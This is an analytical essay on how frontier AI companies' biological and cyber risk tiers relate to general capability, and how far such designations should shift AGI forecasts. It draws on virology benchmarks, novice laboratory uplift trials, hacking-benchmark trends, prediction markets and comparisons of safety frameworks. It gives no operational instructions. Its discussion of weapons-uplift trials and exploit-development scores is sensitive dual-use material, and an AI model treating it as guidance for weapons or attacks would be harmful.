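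The range of models tested also affects the correlation. Ren and colleagues included everything from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and almost any test would put those in the same order. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because models released years apart will rank alike on nearly every test. But tier decisions concern only the few best models. If two tests rank ten models identically, except that one reverses the order of the top three, the rank correlation is still 0.95, even though the tests disagree completely about the order of the models that a forecaster cares about.

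A threshold can also turn gradual progress into a sudden change. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, someone with an 80% chance at each step will finish about 11% of the time, and someone with a 95% chance about 60% of the time. A moderate, steady improvement in a model's advice could therefore take its users from usually failing to usually succeeding. A model could also give good answers about every step and still leave most users unable to finish.

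### Virology questions and weapons plans

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, measures skill at fixing failed laboratory experiments. In the standard version, a correct answer includes every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the experts, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's essay on when models might cross the biological thresholds. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 57.4%.

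Scores have broadly risen with general ability, with exceptions. Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 4 generally more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it did worse on the VCT. On 33 separate questions about biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17, while two older Claude models each did so on 18. Human graders marked that test and Anthropic thought it unreliable, so a difference of one question is weak evidence of a decline. Still, the test showed no gain in dangerous knowledge, even though Opus 4 was clearly better overall.

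Anthropic also tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at several points during training. Some of these snapshots did better on weapons tests, while others did better at hacking or working autonomously. Versions of a model that share most of their training can therefore have different strengths, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability underlying all of them.

The VCT measures potentially dangerous knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes when presenting another model's results. To measure misuse capability more directly, Anthropic ran an uplift trial for Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

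Participants scored 25% on average without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4, and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4, compared with 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 1.53 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Uplift increased in the same order as the models' general ability, which supports the idea that dangerous capabilities and general ability rise together. But the groups were small, the margins of error were over 10 percentage points, and every participant made critical mistakes.

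Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. *AI and Biological Risk* repeats Epoch AI's objection that these limits are hard to interpret. Five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, so either nobody could have reached the upper limit or the scale went above 100%. The trial is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how far Opus 4 was from being dangerous.

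### From answering questions to succeeding in a laboratory

AI models help novices do much better on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology experience problems from eight sets of tests. Those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

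It was still unclear whether such help would carry over to physical work, as one of the organisers of the next trial wrote for METR (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this at Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. For eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together represent the steps of producing a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

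The AI group did no better on the main measure, which was completing the three central tasks. Four of its 77 members succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The available models included o3, which had beaten nearly all the virologists on the VCT, and Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3.

This result does not show that the models were useless. The organisers had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to succeed, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

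The AI group also got further before failing. The organisers tracked 22 stages, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the stage. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group took about six days less on that task.

Models that outperform virologists on benchmarks may have helped novices so little because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and supply the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching someone, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the AI group's confidence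 in the models fell over the eight weeks.

This matters for the correlation studies because they compared general ability with knowledge. The weapons thresholds concern uplift, which also depends on the model's users and how well it can teach them. General ability and virology scores could both rise for years while novices' success in the laboratory rose much more slowly. A company that infers uplift from high scores might then announce the tier well before the danger arrived. The announcement would still give a forecaster some information about general ability, since the scores behind it follow general ability.

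*AI and Biological Risk* summarises a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters how each kind of evidence would change their estimates of the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe. The superforecasters started at 0.38%. They raised their estimate to 0.7% if AI matched a top team of experts on the VCT, and to 3% if AI could also help some non-experts succeed in the laboratory and draft plausible plans for an attack. The experts started at 0.3% and responded more strongly to the test result, raising their estimate to 1.5% for that result and 2.3% for the practical scenario.

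### Biology trials with 2026 models

Newer models seem to help people make fewer serious mistakes in written protocols. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with a model's help. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that card, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, about a catastrophic scenario, no plan combined a large uplift with a good chance of success.

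People using the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures. Results got worse with Opus 4.6, possibly by chance, and then improved with Mythos Preview. A forecaster who looked only at the first two models would have concluded that uplift was falling while general ability rose.

These trials ended with written documents, so they are closer to Anthropic's 2025 trial than to Active Site's. They cannot show whether the better model would have helped Active Site's novices, whose problems included handling cells and choosing materials as well as planning. Mythos Preview's higher VCT score, up from 48.3% for Opus 4.6, cannot show this either.

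### When hacking ability moved ahead

In hacking, a model can carry out the attack itself, so the gap between what it knows and what it can do is smaller. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability is the main example of a dangerous ability ahead of its trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score and plotted it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

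Most of those benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in the ability to discover flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but by then Anthropic's usage credits were helping to pay for the search. More searching with older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms.

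The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found uneven progress across different hacking skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

A model can be ahead of the hacking trend without its hacking being ahead of its general ability. If Mythos Preview was also several months ahead on general tests, its hacking score would be expected. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, though he thought developers' renewed ability to build larger models was itself effectively a break. In his view, the model's hacking had become strong enough to be frightening, but its other abilities had not. This is consistent with general ability rising quickly and becoming dangerous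 in one domain before the others.

Mythos 5, released in June, gives a clearer comparison. Anthropic found it far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at exploit development, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Its AI research ability followed the expected trend and remained well below that of the company's engineers. Anthropic was less sure than before that it fell short of the threshold for novel biological weapons. GPT-6 Astra later showed a similar difference between hacking and biology.

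### How training data can separate them

Hacking ability has lagged behind general ability in two examples from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Its Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, but British and American government testers found it much weaker at exploit development. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on a test where the leading American models averaged 76.2%. It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20.

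The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, as the US government alleges. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would teach a model a lot about programming but very little about attacks. If that is right, general programming skill did not produce hacking skill by itself. This explanation is speculative because it depends on the allegation and on what was in the training data.

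The next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a more direct test because Moonshot deliberately removed content related to cyberattacks from its training data. The company did this because it planned to let anyone download the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that content solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The released version still scored 65.7% on a demanding coding test, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

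A developer can therefore lower a dangerous ability while keeping a model close to the best at programming. But even with the cuts, the new model scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3, which had scored 33.3% on the same exploitation test. The cuts removed about a sixth of what the improvement would otherwise have been. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, spread across hundreds of domains, and says it improved in every one. Most of the gain in hacking seems to have come with that broad training.

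Judging by the Kimi models, a high hazard score is fairly good evidence that a general-purpose model has broad ability, because broad training seems to improve hacking skill too. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks broad ability, since the developer may have removed the relevant data. A developer could also push a model over a threshold with specialised training, though narrow skills alone are unlikely to be enough for planning a long attack against unfamiliar software.

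### What would settle the question

Researchers could repeat the 2024 correlation study with harder tests of dangerous ability and models released within a few months of one another. They would predict each model's hazard score from its general score, then examine the errors. If the errors were small and random, general ability would explain nearly all the differences in hazard scores. If models from one developer consistently did better at hacking than predicted and worse at biology, training choices would matter more. There are few leading models, so researchers would need several rounds of releases to be confident in any pattern.

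More experiments like Moonshot's would distinguish the deep explanation from the contingent one. A developer could train two versions of a model, with and without the dangerous material, and publish hazard and general scores for both. If removing the material greatly reduced the hazard score but left the general score unchanged, the dangerous abilities would be separable from general ability. Epoch AI proposes a related test in which researchers find an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and check whether scores on it still follow general ability. Its analyst admits that outsiders do not know which benchmarks are unusual, because they do not know what the models were trained on.

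For biology, the most useful evidence would be laboratory trials like Active Site's, repeated with each generation of models, because they would help distinguish between the first two views. If general progress brings weapons uplift, novices should succeed more often as models improve on ordinary benchmarks. If laboratory skill is a separate barrier, their success rate should stay low even as the models' test scores rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

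Such trials would have to be much larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, by a standard calculation. Active Site's trial had 153 people in total and took eight weeks. By the end, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models.

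## How far a “cannot rule out” decision should move a forecast

Laboratory trials take months, so when a company announces a safety tier for biological risk, a forecaster often has little evidence beyond its statement that it could not rule the capability out. That statement should change an AGI forecast only if companies are more likely to make it when AGI is near. Most frameworks call for the higher tier whenever tests are inconclusive, and tests can be inconclusive whether AGI is three years away or fifteen.

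### Updating by likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a "cannot rule out" decision should change a forecast. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is the probability they gave AGI arriving by a certain date before the decision. They then estimate how likely the decision was if AGI will arrive by that date and how likely it was if AGI will not. The first estimate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

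As an illustration, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by a given date. Suppose also that a company has a 95% chance of making a precautionary designation this year if AGI will arrive by then, and an 85% chance if it won't. Out of 1,000 possible futures, AGI arrives in time in 300, and the company makes the designation in 285 of those. It also makes the designation in 595 of the other 700. AGI therefore arrives in time in 285 of the 880 futures with a designation, or about 32%, so the designation raises the forecast by roughly two percentage points.

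If the year had passed without a designation, the forecast would have changed much more. Only 15 of the 300 futures with AGI by the date and 105 of the 700 without it lack a designation, so the chance of AGI by the date would fall to 15 in 120, or 12.5%.

The table compares this with an event that few people expected.

| | Expected designation | Surprising event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if AGI arrives by the date | 95% | 50% |
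| Chance if it does not | 85% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| AGI forecast if the event happens | 32% | 52% |
| AGI forecast if it does not | 12.5% | 21% |

Averaged over both outcomes, the expected designation moves the forecast by about 4 points and the surprising event by about 13. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people sceptical of catastrophe from AI and people worried about it used the same idea to look for "cruxes", short-term indicators that would cause the largest expected changes in their views. By that standard, a designation that almost everyone expects is a poor crux.

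### What traders expected before ASL-3

Prediction markets offer a rough check on how surprising a real announcement was. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions written by other users, and the price serves as a probability. One question, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, had a deadline at the end of 2025 and opened long before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May. The price was 59% early on, with 20 traders. It was 65% and then 75% in January 2025, and 72% around April, with 27 traders.

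Anthropic warned in February that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards, yet the price was slightly lower in April than at the end of January. Either traders had already expected such a warning or too few of them were following closely.

The price implies a 72% chance of the announcement, which limits how far the announcement could move the forecast of someone who trusted that price. The new probability that AGI comes soon is the prior multiplied by the chance of the announcement if AGI comes soon, divided by the overall chance of the announcement. Since no chance can exceed 100%, someone who started at 30% could end no higher than 42% (30 divided by 0.72), and only if they believed the announcement was certain in every future where AGI comes soon. If they gave it an 80% chance in those futures, they would end at about 33%.

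The timing was less expected. Manifold's question about the first ASL-3 system, *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system*, gave only 21% to the second quarter of 2025, when the activation came, and 27% to each of the next two quarters. But the quarter depended heavily on when Anthropic planned to launch its next model. If the chance of a second-quarter activation was 24% with AGI near and 20% otherwise, a forecaster who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI was near should move only to 34%. Even an unlikely event justifies only a small update if it was almost equally unlikely on both hypotheses.

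These markets were also small. The timing question had eight traders, and about 25% of its probability was still on quarters that had already ended. A later market, Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, put the chance at 50% before the first half of 2028 and 48% before the second half, but the chance can't fall as the deadline gets later. The markets' prices suggest that ASL-3 surprised few people who followed the subject, but they are too unreliable for a calculation to the nearest percentage point.

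### How the ASL-3 questions resolved

Anthropic activated the safeguards without confirming that Claude Opus 4 needed them, and the people running the markets disagreed about what that meant. The creator of the 72% question at first planned to resolve it as yes. A commenter objected that Anthropic had specifically not claimed that Opus 4 was ASL-3, and the question required an announcement made "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". The creator then held off on resolving it.

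*AI and Biological Risk* reports that the price on Manifold rose to 89% after the activation but had fallen to 37% by autumn, apparently because traders had come to doubt that a hedged statement would count. A forecaster would have been wrong to take the fall as a sign of slower AI progress.

Zvi Mowshowitz ran a similar market there, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, which used Anthropic's definition. It had 60 traders and resolved yes on 23 May 2025, the day after the activation. One trader had argued that the question was about a model's capabilities, not the safety measures applied to it. Someone, apparently Mowshowitz, replied that if Anthropic had to deploy the precautions, that made the model ASL-3.

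The creator of a third Manifold question, on whether misuse or autonomy would be the reason for the first ASL-3 model, decided that Opus 4 did not count yet. In November 2025, the creator planned to resolve it with Claude Opus 4.5, which seemed a clearer case. A fourth Manifold question, *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, treated the May announcement as provisional and allowed six months in case Anthropic moved the model back to ASL-2.

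Part of the trouble was that the questions used Anthropic's 2023 definition, under which a model could be ASL-3. By the time of the activation, the term referred only to safeguards, so the questions had no strictly correct answer. Their resolution dates therefore don't reliably show when a model reached a capability. A forecaster should rely on the wording of Anthropic's announcement instead.

The 72% question required an unhedged announcement, so if traders read the criteria literally, a precautionary activation should have been more likely than 72%. That would make the activation even weaker evidence.

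### OpenAI's High tier in biology

Forecasters were more surprised by OpenAI. In an AI Digest survey from November 2024 to January 2025, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would report a model as High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for the same question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), was 40% in mid-2025, based on nine forecasters.

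OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and replaced that category with one for biology and chemistry. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) predicted that the survey question would resolve as ambiguous for this reason. The Metaculus forecast later stood at 10%, perhaps because forecasters there had the same doubt. The survey's organisers eventually resolved the question as a yes.

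On the survey's odds, this looks like strong evidence of fast progress. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the same 421 respondents had judged general progress quite well:

| Test | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
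| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. If AI had been advancing much faster than respondents thought, the errors should have been larger and mostly in one direction. So the High tier surprised respondents mainly because of biology, or because OpenAI was willing to apply the label. Some had expected the company to avoid reporting higher risks.

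Epoch AI attributes the error mainly to respondents underestimating how much models could help non-experts. It also thinks GPT-5.2 had met the old High standard. The High designation by itself is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI had applied it to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 without definitive evidence.

The survey also suggests that a year's results can do little to settle disagreements about AGI. Respondents who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The results gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's dates, even though benchmarks measure ability more directly than a tier does.

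### Safety margins and saturated tests

Companies raise a tier before a model reaches the danger they are worried about, and Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it could also apply a higher standard when it wasn't sure a model needed one. The wider this safety margin, the more likely a model is to enter it soon even if AGI is decades away. This moves the likelihood ratio toward 1, so the decision should move a forecast less.

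A margin can also make a forecaster's dates too early. Anthropic's original margin was sixfold in effective compute. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the company's later example of a normal year, a model would have reached the warning level about ten months before the dangerous one. Anthropic has since dropped the fixed margin, so outsiders can no longer convert it into months, even roughly.

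Tests that have become too easy for current models (saturated tests) also weaken the signal. Suppose 90% of models that could help someone make a weapon pass a certain test, and 30% of models that could not help also pass. A pass then triples the odds that a model is dangerous. After two more generations, nearly every model can answer the questions, and the pass rates are 100% and 95%. A pass now raises the odds by only about 5%, but the company still has to report that the test did not rule out the danger.

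The progress that saturated the test was real, and a forecaster should count it once, when the scores rose. Later failures to rule out a capability with the same test add almost no evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that biological benchmarks leave out many complications of laboratory work, so a saturated test is also uncertain evidence of real danger.

### Repeated labels and double counting

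Designations tend to come in groups. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as models released with extra protections in 2025. Treating these as four independent signals, each with the ratio of 1.1 from the first example, would raise a forecast from 30% to about 40%. But if all four reflected the same fact, that the usual tests could no longer rule out that the models would help novices, the forecast should stay close to 32%.

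The right figure is probably between the two but nearer the lower one. Three companies tested different models with partly different methods, so the second and third announcements added some confirmation. Models such as GPT-5, which received the label largely by comparison with an earlier model, added less.

Forecasters also double count when they update on a label after already using the evidence behind it. If a virology score led a forecaster to expect AGI sooner, and the company then raises the tier because of the same score, only the company's private evidence is new, which might include expert sessions or trials with people. The forecaster has to calculate the likelihood ratio given the published scores, and for an ordinary precautionary designation it will then be very close to 1.

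*AI and Biological Risk* shows how easily the reasoning can become circular. The paper expected models to help experts develop novel weapons by late 2026, based mainly on the time horizon trend in software tasks. It expected them to help novices do the same by early 2028, but it derived that date from its AGI forecast of 2028, assuming that this ability would arrive shortly before AGI. If a company announced the ability in early 2028, the prediction could fairly be counted as a success. But that success would not be independent support for the AGI forecast, because the prediction was derived from it.

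Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, avoids much of this problem in her predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave numbers for the time horizon and a composite capability index, but not for safety tiers. A year earlier she had forecast OpenAI's risk levels along with benchmarks and revenue, and had done reasonably well on them.

### When a designation deserves more weight

A forecast should move more when a company shows that a model has a capability than when it says it cannot rule the capability out, but how much more depends on how strongly the first announcement led people to expect the second. OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra and confirmed it less than four weeks later. Suppose a forecaster raised the probability that AGI was near from 30% to 32% after the warning, and then thought confirmation was 80% likely if AGI was near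 and 60% likely if it was not. The confirmation would raise the forecast to 39%. If OpenAI had instead tested Astra and found that it fell short, the forecast would have dropped to 19%.

The same reasoning applies to designations that companies could reverse. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 after more study. If it had done so because the model clearly lacked the capabilities of concern, forecasters should have undone their earlier increase and probably lowered their forecasts below their starting point.

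An announcement that comes earlier than expected also deserves more weight, provided that the earlier forecast was credible and was about the same event. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) gave February 2028 as its estimate for a model that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold in November 2026, about 15 months sooner. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate came from only two forecasters, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold in between, and the company was describing its expected pace rather than a particular model.

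Forecasters can prepare for the next announcement by writing down its probability. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* gives a 78% chance of such an announcement, or equivalent safeguards, before 21 May 2027. Anthropic would most likely do this by activating measures that its policy already requires after the November statement, such as closer monitoring of its own AI development. It has a target of 1 January 2027 for some of these measures, and its next Risk Report is due around February. A forecaster who accepts the 78% and gives AGI a 30% chance beforehand could raise that 30% to at most 38% after the announcement, and should raise it much less if the activation follows a published timetable.

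If nothing qualifies by May, the simple formula gives a larger fall, but that would also be partly misleading. FutureSearch notes that a newly listed company may be cautious about formal declarations, or may describe new safeguards as routine policy updates. Either could happen even if the models improved as expected. The fall to 12.5% in the first example assumed that the forecaster had already included these possibilities in the 5% and 15% chances of no designation.

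### The biorisk survey

Experts can be badly wrong about when a dangerous ability will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and predicted when AI would reach several abilities that might increase this risk. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which most participants expected to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

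The institute's next survey complicates the conclusion in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that experts consistently underestimate the pace of AI progress in their own fields. Before the results of the Active Site trial by Hong and colleagues came out, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted what share of novices would complete the main laboratory tasks. The median forecast for novices with AI was 27%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters, although the groups were small. Forecasters had expected AI to take much longer than it did to match experts on a written test, but they also expected it to help beginners in the lab much more than it did.

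These errors have different implications for timelines. The early test result was evidence that models were acquiring expert knowledge faster than biologists thought, so a biologist who expected AGI to be far off had some reason to expect it sooner. The trial was evidence that this knowledge was harder to turn into practical success. Both findings should inform how a forecaster interprets a biological designation that rests on written tests.

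The survey also asked about risk, and a risk estimate can change for reasons unrelated to AGI. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. That increase reflects how the ability might make attacks or accidents more likely. An AGI forecast should change only if the ability is a sign of how fast AI is advancing. Someone who thought o3's result was equally likely whether AGI was near or far could raise their risk estimate to 1.5% and leave their AGI forecast at 30%.

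Safeguards can also lower risk without changing the models or the date of AGI. Experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

People may also revise their risk estimates less than they say they will. By the time of the second survey, o3 had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk, yet the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. This isn't a direct test of anyone's consistency, because the participants were different and some may have counted on new safeguards. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

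The Forecasting Research Institute also recorded a baseline for future trials: the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The institute did not ask them how a much higher success rate would change their AGI dates. That would depend on how much more likely they thought such a result was if AGI is close than if it is not.

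## Whether different companies' tiers can be combined into one index

A single designation usually justifies only a small update, so a forecaster might track the total across companies instead. That total is only useful if crossings at different companies mean roughly the same thing. There were four main announcements from May to December 2025 and five in 2026 through early December, which looks like steady progress. Without Google DeepMind's two early warnings, the count rises from two to five, and progress seems to have sped up.

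### Biological thresholds side by side

The table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The April 2026 version of that framework added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover less serious harm than its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

| Threshold | Who gets help | What they could do | Compared with |
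|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it, with catastrophic damage possible | No baseline stated |
| OpenAI High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind TCL | People with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
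| Google DeepMind CCL | People with low to medium resources | Add to expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Develop and use a new kind of weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or let the AI complete the synthesis by itself | No baseline stated |

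Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High are the closest match, because both concern people with some technical background. Google DeepMind describes people by their resources instead of their training, so its thresholds could cover a trained microbiologist with little money as well as an amateur.

A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose 5% of some group could make a weapon with only the internet, 10% with the best AI models of 2023, and 20% with a new model. The new model's uplift is fourfold against the first baseline and twofold against the second. A company that compares its models with a world without AI will therefore tend to report crossing a threshold earlier than one that compares them with 2023 models, even if both run the same tests.

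The companies' tiers also refer to different amounts of harm. For new weapons, Anthropic means events at least comparable to COVID-19. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind gives no figure. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the GovAI team, notes that its two biological levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", a difference the framework does not explain. Google DeepMind also includes radiological and nuclear weapons in this domain. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped them in February 2026.

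The companies also record inconclusive results differently. OpenAI treats a model with such results as High, and Anthropic treats it as having the capability. Google DeepMind leaves the question open with a separate designation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL".

### Hacking thresholds

Because Anthropic has no hacking tier, an index would give every Claude model a zero there, however well it could hack.

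OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have hacking tiers, but they measure different things. OpenAI's Critical tier concerns attacks on well-protected systems, whereas Google DeepMind asks how much a model would lower an attacker's costs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. The company divided each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, and asked specialists what each stage cost and how much of it AI could automate. A model that researched victims and wrote convincing phishing emails might save attackers a lot of money without finding an unknown software flaw, so it could count toward Google DeepMind's level while remaining far from OpenAI's Critical tier.

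### How Google DeepMind's alerts work

An alert is an early warning that a Gemini model may soon reach a CCL. When a model sets one off, experts estimate how close it is to the CCL, and the company prepares a response, usually more safeguards. If they decide the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the company may change the alert threshold instead. A later model with the same abilities might then set off no alert.

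Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, shows why an alert can be hard to count. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reports that Google DeepMind judged the model to know enough about certain weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL, and added safeguards in the meantime. Anthropic had been similarly uncertain about Claude Opus 4 ten weeks earlier, but an index would record its decision as a tier activation and Google DeepMind's as an alert.

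Press coverage makes it harder to code models' tiers for an index. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", which a reader could easily take to mean a Critical Capability Level (CCL). By November, Google DeepMind had completed its analysis and concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. Anyone keeping an index would have to decide whether to revise the August entry.

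In September 2025, between the alert and that conclusion, the company changed its definition of the CCL. The old definition covered models that could give a "low-resourced actor" significant help, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one is based on additional expected harm, which also depends on factors such as how many people would attempt an attack. Google DeepMind (2025) said it was sharpening its definitions to identify the most critical threats.

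Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the biological alert threshold in November 2025, although it did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on a set of laboratory biology tests and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. An index that counted alerts would show Google's models becoming less dangerous in biology, when the main change was in how the company assessed them. The new method may well be better for managing risk, but it makes the level less useful as a measure of ability.

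An index of companies' tiers would have shown no improvement in hacking from Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro, because both models reached the alert threshold and fell short of the CCL. Yet Deep Think solved four of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's main hacking benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro still had much room to improve, since it solved none of 13 newer challenges from beginning to end.

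Later models in the Gemini 3 family stayed below the CCLs as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the hacking alert, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) reports alerts in both biology and hacking. Some experts got accurate, usable information from the model for every stage of the two weapons scenarios tested. The company still concluded with "reasonable confidence" that the model had not reached the CCL, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model toward some of the details.

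It also ruled out the biological TCL, which is odd because the model had triggered the alert for the CCL, and the CCL concerns more serious harm. Presumably a few worrying results can trigger an alert, while a decision about a TCL or CCL is based on all the evidence. Either way, a forecaster cannot treat the alert, the TCL and the CCL as successive levels on one scale.

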